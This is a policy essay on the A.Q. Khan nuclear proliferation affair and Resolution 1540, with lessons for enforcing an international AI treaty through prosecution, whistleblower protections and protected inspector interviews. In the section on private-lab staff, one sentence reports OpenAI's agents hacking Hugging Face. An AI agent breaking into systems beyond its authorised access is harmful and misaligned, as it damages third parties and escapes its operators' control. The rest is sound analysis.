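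Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994, had given a different explanation in August 2005. He told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. In a milder version from the news site Expatica, the Americans suggested that blocking Khan's access to Urenco would be enough. Lubbers also said that American pressure had kept the Dutch from summoning Khan again in 1985, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*.

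The US State Department declined to discuss the claim, and Donner said no source known to him supported it. The court's file on Khan, which might have helped, had disappeared. Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced him, suspected a political motive, according to Dawn's *Dutch court loses Dr Qadeer*. Donner thought archivists had probably destroyed the file in the 1990s under the ordinary rules, though nobody had recorded doing so. He also said a criminal file was the least likely place to find traces of a foreign intelligence service.

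Lubbers held relevant offices in both 1975 and 1986, so his account deserves some weight, but he gave it 30 years after the earlier date and produced no document to support it. The refusal to extradite Khan is enough to explain why the Dutch gave up in 1986, but not why they left him alone in 1975, when he was still in the country. Weak evidence against him might explain that.

### What the laboratory bought and sold

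In 1976 Pakistan set up a secret enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and soon put Khan in charge. It was a state body, and in 1981 the country's military ruler renamed it after him. Khan later claimed it was making weapon-grade uranium by 1982.

The laboratory relied on foreign parts. Fitzpatrick (2007) reports in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that Pakistan's embassies in Europe sent equipment home in diplomatic bags. Its buyers paid up to 50 percent above the market price and hid a critical component in a long list of useless ones. One Dutch shipment contained 6,500 tubes of a special hard type, according to the US Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980).

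From the late 1980s, Khan also sold nuclear technology to other countries. In 1987 members of his network met Iranian officials in Dubai and agreed to supply drawings and sample parts for centrifuges. In the mid-1990s Iran bought more drawings and parts for about 500 machines. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, by Musharraf's later count, most of them around the end of the 1990s. Khan's associates also offered enrichment technology and bomb designs to Iraq in 1990, but no deal resulted.

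Libya was the most ambitious customer. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and it later ordered 10,000 of an advanced model. Khan's network also supplied uranium gas and plans for a nuclear weapon. Fitzpatrick writes that the contract required Khan to make the parts, assemble the centrifuges elsewhere, and install and run them outside Tripoli. Libya got rather little for its money. Much of the equipment barely left its packing crates, and apart from parts made in a Malaysian factory, much of it was second-hand from Pakistan's own program, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*.

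In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies traced a shipment of Malaysian centrifuge parts to the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya. The owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. Libya, which had already been in secret talks with Britain and the United States, renounced its nuclear program in December and handed over its records. According to the Arms Control Association, these disclosures forced Pakistan into a two-month investigation. Khan had reportedly written to his Iranian clients, urging them to destroy some facilities and tell inspectors that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

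Pakistan had been able to investigate Khan for years before this, and he was living in Islamabad as an adviser to the president. It acted after one of his customers gave foreign governments the evidence.

### Confession, pardon and release

Khan confessed in English on state television on 4 February 2004. He took full responsibility and said that the government had never authorised the sales. Musharraf's pardon left him under house arrest but spared him a trial, where he could have called generals as witnesses and described who had approved what.

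The confession did not lead to an independent investigation. By May 2007, only Pakistan's military had questioned Khan, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*. Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or the United States interview him, though it passed on some written questions. In 2005 it lent the agency centrifuge parts, which helped inspectors establish that most of the enriched uranium traces they had found in Iran came from Pakistani equipment. The government was willing to help outsiders understand Iran's program but not Pakistan's own role in it. In 2006 it declared the case closed.

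On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court released Khan from house arrest, on terms the government kept secret. The State Department called him a serious proliferation risk. He founded a political party in 2012, and when he died in 2021 Pakistan gave him a state funeral.

Five years of house arrest is a real punishment, but it mostly kept Khan away from foreign investigators, which suited the government. The Dutch court had sentenced him to four years for stealing the secrets.

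### What the government knew

Investigators agree that the Pakistani state directed Khan's purchases. They disagree about whether it directed his sales, tolerated them or missed them.

The journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark argued in 2007 that the military ran the sales as state policy and used Khan to take the blame. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, similarly complains that closing the case hid the extent of state agencies' complicity. Mishra was writing for an Indian defence institute, so some readers will discount his view. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000. The government denied it. Khan gained from spreading the blame, but the state also had a motive for a deal, because it was buying ballistic missiles from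 North Korea.

David Albright, an American physicist who has studied the network for decades, thinks Pakistan's government knew about Khan's activities and ignored them because it needed him for its own weapons program, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. *End of AQ network* (2009), a blog post that appears to reproduce part of the IISS study, dates official suspicions to 1989 and describes several governments that worried about the laboratory but did not stop Khan. Mian suspects that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask so that they could deny knowledge if Washington confronted them.

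Others emphasise how little control the state had. In a 2005 thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Christopher Clary called the affair the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*. Fitzpatrick told Dawn that his team did not think Pakistan had purposely sold the technology to raise money for its nuclear program. He thinks the state's complicity was greatest in the purchases for Kahuta and least in the sales to Libya, which he considers almost entirely private.

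State involvement probably differed by customer. The case for state direction is strongest for North Korea. It is weakest for Libya, because many of the parts came from a Malaysian factory that Pakistan did not control. But Libya also received used centrifuges from Pakistan's own program, which had to leave a site that the army guarded. For the sales as a whole, the evidence fits toleration better than ignorance. The IISS study more cautiously concludes that the government "should have known".

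Pakistan would not escape responsibility under the attribution rules just because Khan had exceeded his authority, though the rules might not cover a sale made purely for private profit. The lack of a trial does not show whether the government was involved, because it had a reason to avoid one either way. If it had directed the sales, Khan could have exposed it. If it had tolerated them, his evidence would have embarrassed several governments and army chiefs. If it had missed them, prosecuting him would have meant jailing the country's most popular scientist and revealing its own incompetence.

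### Why allies held back

The United States had an early opportunity to punish Pakistan and largely gave it up. In April 1979 it cut off economic and military aid over Kahuta, as American law required. Nine months later, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, it offered to waive the sanctions and provide hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Mian. The aid grew into two packages worth billions. The United States reimposed sanctions after the Soviet army left, then lifted them in 2001 to win Pakistan's support for the American war in Afghanistan.

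When Khan confessed, American forces in Afghanistan relied on Pakistan for supply routes and for help hunting al-Qaeda. Musharraf had survived two assassination attempts in December 2003, and his allies worried about who might replace him. In June 2004, four months after the pardon, the United States designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons.

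American officials may also have valued information more than a trial. They wanted to know what Khan had sold and who else was selling, and Pakistan could stop cooperating at any time. Their restraint brought some information and the centrifuge parts, but it also showed other governments that a useful ally could shield a man who had sold bomb designs and keep its aid. In January 2009 the State Department imposed sanctions on Khan, 12 other people and three companies, but not on Pakistan.

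Some of Khan's foreign associates faced courts, though most received light punishment. In 2007 Fitzpatrick counted about 40 publicly identified associates, of whom only a few were in prison. According to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's who supplied Kahuta for years, received a one-year prison sentence in 1985, which an appeals court reduced to a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. He kept trading, and in 2005 another court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000. A South African court gave the engineer Gerhard Wisser an 18-year sentence but suspended all of it. Malaysia held Khan's deputy, B.S.A. Tahir, for four years without trial. In Switzerland the suspects were the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, whom the CIA had recruited as informants. In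 May 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed much of the evidence against them, including weapon designs. It said that the designs might otherwise reach terrorists. Critics suspected that it also wanted to protect the CIA, since Washington had pressed Switzerland not to keep the material. A court convicted all three men in 2012, but none of them had to go back to prison.

The Swiss case makes the contrast between Pakistan and other countries less clear. The Tinners were private citizens of a country with independent courts, but their government still damaged the case against them when foreign intelligence interests were at stake. Swiss prosecutors continued anyway and won convictions, which nobody in Pakistan tried to do.

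### Resolution 1540 and the person with state authority

The Khan affair helped persuade governments that private sellers, not only states, could spread weapons technology. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution binds every UN member, including those such as Pakistan that have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

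UN Security Council Resolution 1540 sets three main duties. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire or transfer such weapons, or to help others do so. They must also control related materials, including at their borders. The Slebos case shows why the second duty was needed. Slebos said openly that he had helped Pakistan get the bomb, but Donner told parliament that Dutch law had no offence for that, so prosecutors had to rely on export violations.

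A footnote to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The resolution's duty to criminalize therefore does not cover a weapons scientist working on his government's orders. If Khan's sales to North Korea were state policy, the resolution would not have required Pakistan to prosecute him even if it had been in force at the time. Authority to break international law is arguably never "lawful", but the home government would be the first to decide that question, and its courts would probably accept its answer.

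Pakistan's official account, in which Khan acted alone, would make him the kind of seller the resolution covers. Pakistan avoided that consequence by insisting that the final preamble refer to an effective response "henceforth". Its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that this made the resolution apply only to later events. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that the sponsors added the clarification to satisfy Pakistan, which wanted to protect itself from further pressure over Khan. American officials were also in a hurry because Pakistan was due to take over the Council's presidency in May.

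Akram added that Pakistan "will not accept any demand for access, much less inspections" of its nuclear facilities. This did not breach the resolution, which gives nobody a right to inspect. States follow their own procedures in choosing laws that are "appropriate" and "effective", and they report on those laws to a committee of the Council. Germany's ambassador pointed out that punishing a state that failed to adopt such laws would take a further Council decision. Any of the five permanent members could veto that decision.

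Resolution 1540 changed some national laws. In September 2004 Pakistan passed an export control act with prison terms of up to 14 years, which could deter a successor to Khan who lacks official backing. Fitzpatrick regretted that the resolution set no common standards, and in 2007 he thought only a handful of countries enforced their controls with thorough investigations and strict penalties. Many developing countries also resented the Security Council for imposing duties they thought belonged in a treaty.

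An AI treaty that only required its members to criminalize forbidden training by private developers would have the same gap. Members would have to punish companies acting alone, but not companies acting on state orders. Resolution 1540's phrase "lawful authority" has much the same effect as the exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" in American state laws on frontier AI, but in the treaty the exemption would be part of the international rule itself.

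### An AI lab chief in Khan's position

If the head of a nationalized lab secretly sold a forbidden model to a friendly government and intelligence agencies found out, the home government would have the same reasons as Pakistan to avoid a trial. It might still need the lab chief's skills, the public might admire the chief, and the defence would ask in court who else had known. A quick confession, a pardon and a comfortable confinement would solve most of these problems. Allies that depended on the home government for chips, bases or intelligence would be tempted to accept that outcome.

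The more likely violation, though, is that the lab chief trains a model above the treaty's cap because the government wants it. The closer parallel here is Khan's purchases for Kahuta, which broke other countries' laws on Pakistan's behalf. Pakistan never considered punishing him for those, and twice gave him its highest civilian honour. An assessor should put the chance of prosecution at home close to zero for a training run the state ordered, and only somewhat higher for an unauthorised sale by someone the state still needs.

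The Khan case is an imperfect parallel for an AI treaty, and some of the differences favour a treaty. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its partners could not accuse it of breaking that treaty. A state that joined an AI treaty and then shielded a violator could itself be in breach, if the treaty also required members to punish violations by state projects. That would strengthen the legal case against the state, but American law required sanctions on Pakistan in 1979, and the president found a way round the requirement within a year.

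Lab chiefs may also be easier to replace than Khan was. He built his reputation over two decades as the man who had answered India's bomb, and he controlled suppliers whom few other Pakistanis knew. Several companies can train frontier models, and their senior staff move between them. A government under pressure might therefore readily sacrifice a lab chief, which would look like enforcement while the officials who gave the order kept their jobs. But a lab chief with shares, property or a second passport abroad would have more to fear from foreign courts and sanctions than Khan, who could stay in Pakistan.

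Violations of an AI treaty could be harder to detect than Khan's sales were. His network was exposed largely because one of its customers changed sides and handed over crates of equipment. A government that trains a model for its own use has no customer who could expose it. If it did pass the model to an ally, it could send a copy electronically, so there would be no shipment to intercept like the one diverted to Taranto. But the training would still need a large data centre, which foreign intelligence has a fair chance of noticing.

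Khan is also a single case, and Pakistan had the same army and much the same strategic needs throughout the affair. A change of government can make a state more willing to prosecute. Wouter Basson ran the secret chemical and biological weapons project of South Africa's apartheid-era army. He went on trial only in 1999, years after the government that employed him had lost power, and a judge acquitted him in 2002. Even so, an official in a country with regular elections might reasonably worry more about the next government than about the one giving the orders.

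## Whether insiders can still report a state project

Prosecution at home matters only after somebody has exposed the violation, and staff are among the people best placed to do that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors named in the papers on OpenAI's GPT-4 (287), Meta's Llama 3 (529) and Google's Gemini (1,254). These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A company can threaten all these workers with dismissal and lawsuits, but a state can also imprison them and act against their families.

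### What staff at private labs can say

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to promise never to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

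Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this resignation and the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did more than any other events to build support for AI legislation in Congress. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills under discussion that month, including one that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development.

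These people warned about dangers in general terms, and none of them revealed a training run that their employer was hiding. Their cases are good evidence that lab staff will criticise their employers in public, but weaker evidence that somebody would report a specific violation. A treaty could make reporting easier, since an employee could point to a rule that the company had broken. But speaking up can still be risky. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering raising their own concerns can easily tell whether the dismissal was retaliation.

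California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, unless the employee is reporting a breach of the act itself. The act's exclusion for lawful federal activity seems to apply to these protections too. An engineer who reported a dangerous model that her company was training for the Pentagon might therefore have no protection.

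The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far for that reason. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups back the bill and blames nondisclosure and severance agreements for discouraging staff from going to the government. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September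 Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent. The act was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Whistleblower protections may be getting more likely to become law. Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and Wiblin sees signs that such protections could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

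These laws and bills protect reports to domestic authorities and, in some cases, to the employer or the public. None protects an employee who reports to a treaty partner. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, an American who takes trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. A 2016 statute gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a crime, but only if they go to American officials or a lawyer.

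Domestic reporting channels are usually enough when the violator is a company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. That regulator would answer to the president, so it would be little help against a training run the White House had ordered.

### Inside a classified project

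A government that takes over a training run can choose who stays. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship and a background investigation, which would exclude many foreign researchers at American labs. People with doubts would tend to leave at the start, before they know much. Their departure might alert foreign intelligence agencies, but the remaining staff would be those least inclined to talk.

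Insiders who stay on a state project sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life. Many also have to accept prepublication review, submitting anything they write about their work to the government before publishing it. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take all his earnings from the book.

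The Espionage Act of 1917 carries heavier penalties. Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring ten years in prison on each count, and giving it to a foreign government can bring life or, in some cases, death. The act has no public interest defence, so a defendant can be convicted even if the disclosure did more good than harm. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for leaking a secret history of the Vietnam War, his lawyer asked him why he had copied it, and the judge would not let him answer. Ellsberg went free only because the judge dismissed the case over government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, to five years and three months for sending a news site one report about Russian hacking.

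Intelligence staff and contractors can legally take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress, and the law forbids their employers to retaliate. A member of Congress who opposed the president might well act on such a report, particularly once the opposition controls both houses. But the committees would receive it in secret, and a member who passed it to a treaty partner would be taking a serious legal risk. In November 2026 Trump also directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work and to cooperate with it on the answers, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The directive concerns companies' answers to Congress, but it could also discourage an employee from approaching a committee alone.

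The 2009 executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal a violation of law. If Congress had made the forbidden training a crime without exempting federal projects, an insider could argue that the project was improperly classified. That argument would help with a complaint to an inspector general, but it would be a poor defence in court, because the Espionage Act protects information relating to national defence whether or not it is properly classified.

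China restricts insiders even more. Under its state secrets law, revised in 2024, staff who leave secret work go through a supervised period during which they need permission to travel abroad or take certain jobs. Under the criminal law, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Courts can impose death for the gravest harm. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced a former engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu, to death for selling secrets to foreign agencies. Liu apparently acted for money, so his case is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who reported a treaty violation. China also pays citizens for reporting threats to national security, with rewards that can exceed 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so colleagues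 have a financial reason to report an engineer who talks to foreigners.

A state project is harder to keep secret when a firm is compelled to carry it out. A secret order may bind a few managers and engineers, while many others see parts of the work without being told its purpose. Baker and colleagues list people who might notice a hidden cluster of AI chips, including construction and maintenance crews, suppliers, security guards, and finance and procurement staff. An electrician would not know that a training run had exceeded a treaty's cap, but could know that a building drew 200 megawatts and did not appear on any list. A military program with its own sites and suppliers would employ far fewer such workers without a security clearance.

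### People who exposed weapons work

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have military aircraft, but the government was breaking the treaty when the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article in March 1929 suggesting that the army was secretly building up an air force. In November 1931 Germany's highest court convicted the article's author, the aviation writer Walter Kreiser, and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying military secrets, and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December. The Nazis arrested him two months later and sent him to concentration camps. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while a prisoner and died of tuberculosis in 1938, still under police guard.

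The court's rulings required citizens who wanted the law enforced to go to the German authorities, never to a foreign government. In Ossietzky's case, those authorities were breaking the treaty themselves. The Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927, and no government used the article to force a halt to the violations. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen the case.

The other three cases involved no clear breach of an arms control treaty in force. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, photographed it from inside and gave the pictures to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shortly before publication, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A closed court convicted him of treason and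 espionage in 1988. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has barred him from leaving the country, restricted his contact with foreigners, and jailed him again for breaking those rules. After his disclosures, outside experts greatly raised their estimates of Israel's arsenal, but no government punished Israel for it.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a Moscow institute, revealed in September 1992 that Russia had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature the following January. Prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets and jailed him twice, for a few weeks in all. They dropped the case in March 1994, and he moved to the United States. The convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals more than 25 years after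 his disclosure, and only after Russian agents had used one in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England.

Alexander Nikitin, a retired Russian naval captain, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive waste and accidents in the Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him for treason in February 1996 and held him for ten months. Its case relied partly on secret decrees that Nikitin could not have read. A St Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2000, more than four years after his arrest.

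The outcome seems to have depended more on the country and the period than on whether a treaty existed. Russia in the 1990s had relatively independent courts and wanted Western approval, and both of its defendants ended up free. Ossietzky had exposed a breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but that did not help him. Versailles may be a misleading example, though, because the victors imposed it on Germany and many Germans felt no moral duty to obey it. An insider who reported a breach of a treaty that their own parliament had freely ratified might get more sympathy at home.

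Four famous cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude insiders who quietly tell a foreign intelligence agency and are never caught, and insiders whom the state silences before anyone hears of the disclosure. Several Soviet and Iraqi officials who defected revealed a good deal about their countries' weapons programs, but they did so from abroad.

### Interviews with Iraqi scientists

In 2002 UN inspectors tried to question Iraqi weapons scientists who were still under their government's control. Security Council Resolution 1441 gave the inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help them travel with their families. The United States pressed the inspectors to use the travel provision. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, was reluctant and said his organization would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency.

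On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his team had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad, and that all of them would speak only at the offices of Iraq's own monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. After more pressure on Baghdad, some agreed to talk alone. By 7 March, ten of the 38 people approached had accepted the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Some scientists wanted to tape their interviews, and the inspectors suspected that officials would ask for the tapes. The inspectors left on 18 March, before the American invasion, without interviewing anyone abroad.

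President George W. Bush claimed that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of scientists who cooperated with UN inspectors, along with their families. Much American intelligence about Iraq at the time was wrong, and this claim may have been too, but the scientists had good reason to fear such reprisals.

After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them years earlier. Washington had treated scientists' refusals to be interviewed in private as evidence of guilt, but most of those scientists had no hidden stockpile to report. Scientists who feared the regime would refuse whether or not the regime had something to hide, so an inspector can learn very little from a refusal. An AI treaty that relied on interviews would have the same weakness unless staff could talk safely.

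Resolution 1441 was also unusual because the Security Council imposed it on a country that had lost a war and was under threat of another. States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by choice, and it lets inspectors interview staff only in the presence of representatives of the inspected state, who may object to questions. An AI treaty that allowed private interviews would go further on that point than the most intrusive arms control treaty now in force.

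### How a protected visit would work

Baker and colleagues call the state under inspection the Prover and the party checking on it the Verifier. Their design assumes that the Prover may watch employees on camera and tamper with their computers. Encrypted messages are little use under those conditions, so the researchers propose that employees meet the Verifier in person, in a building that the Verifier physically secures.

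The Prover would have to send its relevant staff to the building at regular intervals. It could be an office near the lab, to keep visits short. All visits would last equally long, so that the Prover could not identify an informant by the length of a visit. Sending everybody would be impractical for the biggest suppliers, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people. Their visits would have to focus on the people most likely to know something.

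The Prover could leave key people off its list or send impostors. The Verifier could compare the list with research papers and social media, test whether visitors know what someone in their job should know, and ask whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Visitors could also report the deception. States will object to providing the list because it gives a hostile foreign power the names of their best AI engineers. Iranian officials, for example, have accused the IAEA of exposing nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

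Inside the building, the employee would check what the Prover had declared about the lab's work. One arrangement uses a computer that holds the declared training code and the declared split of computing power between projects. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen. An engineer whose team had used 20,000 chips all spring could notice that the declaration listed only 5,000 for it. The best feature of the design is that an employee can expose a violation this way without already knowing about it. The Verifier would take away only a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, to check that they matched the Prover's declarations elsewhere.

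The two sides would agree in advance what the Verifier may ask and what an employee may reveal. An employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. Afterwards, the Prover could ask its staff whether the Verifier had tried to obtain commercial secrets. This protects the Prover but also gives it a legitimate reason to question every employee after each visit.

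The Verifier could also conduct ordinary interviews with staff who do not intend to report anything. Staff who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another under questioning. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Finally, staff need a reason to talk. The same design could include training, a culture that respects whistleblowers, money, and asylum or refugee status. The payments would follow the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps collect. It reported awarding them about $600 million in 2023. To discourage false accusations, the Verifier could pay only after independently confirming a report.

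Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work and say there is strong precedent for them, even though they assume governments are heavily involved in the AI projects under inspection. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these methods unclear. They suspect a determined state could defeat them by dividing the work into small compartments and choosing loyal staff, and add that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

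The more cautious view fits the evidence better. The best precedents come from domestic programs, where the government receiving the report wants the violation stopped and can protect the person who reports it. In Iraq, where inspectors faced a hostile state, most of the people they approached refused a private interview.

### When the state holds the family

A security service that cannot punish an engineer abroad can still threaten the engineer's parents or children at home. Each proposed protection works differently against that threat.

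Visits of equal length protect an informant's family as long as nobody can work out who talked. If 400 employees make identical visits every three months, and one of them reports a hidden data centre that only 12 people know about, a demand by the Verifier to inspect that building cuts the suspects from 400 to 12. A state willing to interrogate or punish all 12 will probably find the right one. The Verifier could hide the source by inspecting several innocent sites at the same time, or by waiting until satellite images gave it another reason to ask. But a training run may take only a few months, and waiting could use up most of that time. The method protects people best when many employees could have known the reported fact, such as a false total for the lab's chips, and the most secret projects will have the fewest such facts.

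Interviewing an engineer in a third country, as Resolution 1441 allowed, takes the engineer out of the state's immediate reach. A spouse and children could come, but parents and siblings would normally stay behind. The home state also controls passports. In 2025 news reports said DeepSeek was holding the passports of some of its staff. A treaty could oblige states to let listed staff travel with their families, and a refusal would at least be visible to the other members. After Iraq, though, those members should be careful about treating a refusal as an admission. Being abroad is not always safe either, as the abduction of Vanunu and the attack on Skripal show.

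Asylum is the only protection that lasts, but it is the worst at hiding the informant's identity, because the informant never goes home. That may not matter much if the family has left too, but otherwise the state knows at once whose relatives to question. Asylum therefore suits single people and families already abroad. Anyone else has reason to delay reporting until their relatives are out, which may be too late to stop a training run. Other governments could offer places in advance to a whole household, including parents, but the state will be suspicious if an engineer's entire family applies for passports.

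A reward does little for an informant who stays in the country, because sudden wealth attracts attention and no sum compensates for a relative in prison. The Verifier could hold the reward abroad until the informant or the family could collect it, but this would mainly help people who already planned to leave.

The agreed limits on disclosure are the only protection meant to change the state's own behaviour. If a state has accepted in a treaty that staff may report certain facts, punishing someone for doing so is a second violation, and other members could demand to see the person and their family alive and free. That could deter a government that still cares about staying in the treaty. A government already hiding a forbidden project has less to lose, and it can charge the employee with something else. OpenAI and one of its former executives still dispute why she was dismissed, and foreign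 inspectors would find it much harder to establish whether an engineer in Hefei had been imprisoned for tax fraud or for reporting the project.

A state can also threaten employees' relatives to make the employees confirm false declarations at every inspection. If inspectors treated those answers as evidence of compliance, their visits would make a covert project harder to detect. Interviews that reveal no violation should therefore count as evidence only where staff could plausibly have answered differently, and a state that imprisons critics' relatives does not meet that condition.

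The difficulty is smaller in countries with independent courts. An American engineer who told an international inspector about a classified run would risk a long prison sentence, but the government would be unlikely to threaten the engineer's parents. The reporting channel would work better against the United States than against China, which gives Washington a reason to refuse a treaty that depended on it. American negotiators might argue that China would gain from stricter checks on American labs while its own engineers stayed silent.

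### Paying people to inform on their country

One weakness in Baker and colleagues' comparison with the Securities and Exchange Commission is that the commission rewards citizens for helping their government enforce its own law, while a treaty would reward them for helping foreigners catch their government. Most people in the home country would see that as paying someone to commit treason, and the state's prosecutors would call it that. German courts in Ossietzky's time took much the same view of citizens who appealed to foreign governments, even without payment.

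A defender of rewards can answer that the state agreed to the program when it signed the treaty, so an informant is helping to enforce the country's own promise. This argument is strongest if the legislature has ratified the treaty and passed a law allowing reports to inspectors. It is weaker if a new government has come to power on a promise to leave the treaty, because many citizens would then see the informant as defying the country's decision, even if the treaty was still legally in force.

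Who funds the rewards also matters. Few American senators would vote for a treaty that let Beijing pay OpenAI's engineers for information, and Chinese officials would likewise oppose American payments to DeepSeek's staff. Both governments could more easily defend rewards paid on a fixed scale by an international organization that all members fund, but a jury or a security service may still treat them like payments from a foreign government.

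Paid evidence is also easier to dismiss. The accused state would say that the Verifier had paid for a false story, and sometimes it would be right. An Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which American officials repeated before the 2003 war. Paying only for confirmed reports guards against such inventions, but it delays payment, and informants who have taken the risk of reporting may get nothing if inspectors cannot get into the site.

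Rewards may even put off the people most likely to speak. Coxon and Kokotajlo gave moral reasons for their warnings, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a great deal of money. An engineer with similar motives might not want to be seen as having sold a secret. Grassley's bill offers no cash rewards and concentrates on protecting people from retaliation. An AI treaty could similarly promise informants only what they had lost, by replacing their salaries and pensions and paying to resettle their families. This would be harder to portray as a bribe, though it would still depend on getting the families out.

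## How earlier state weapons programs hid and were found

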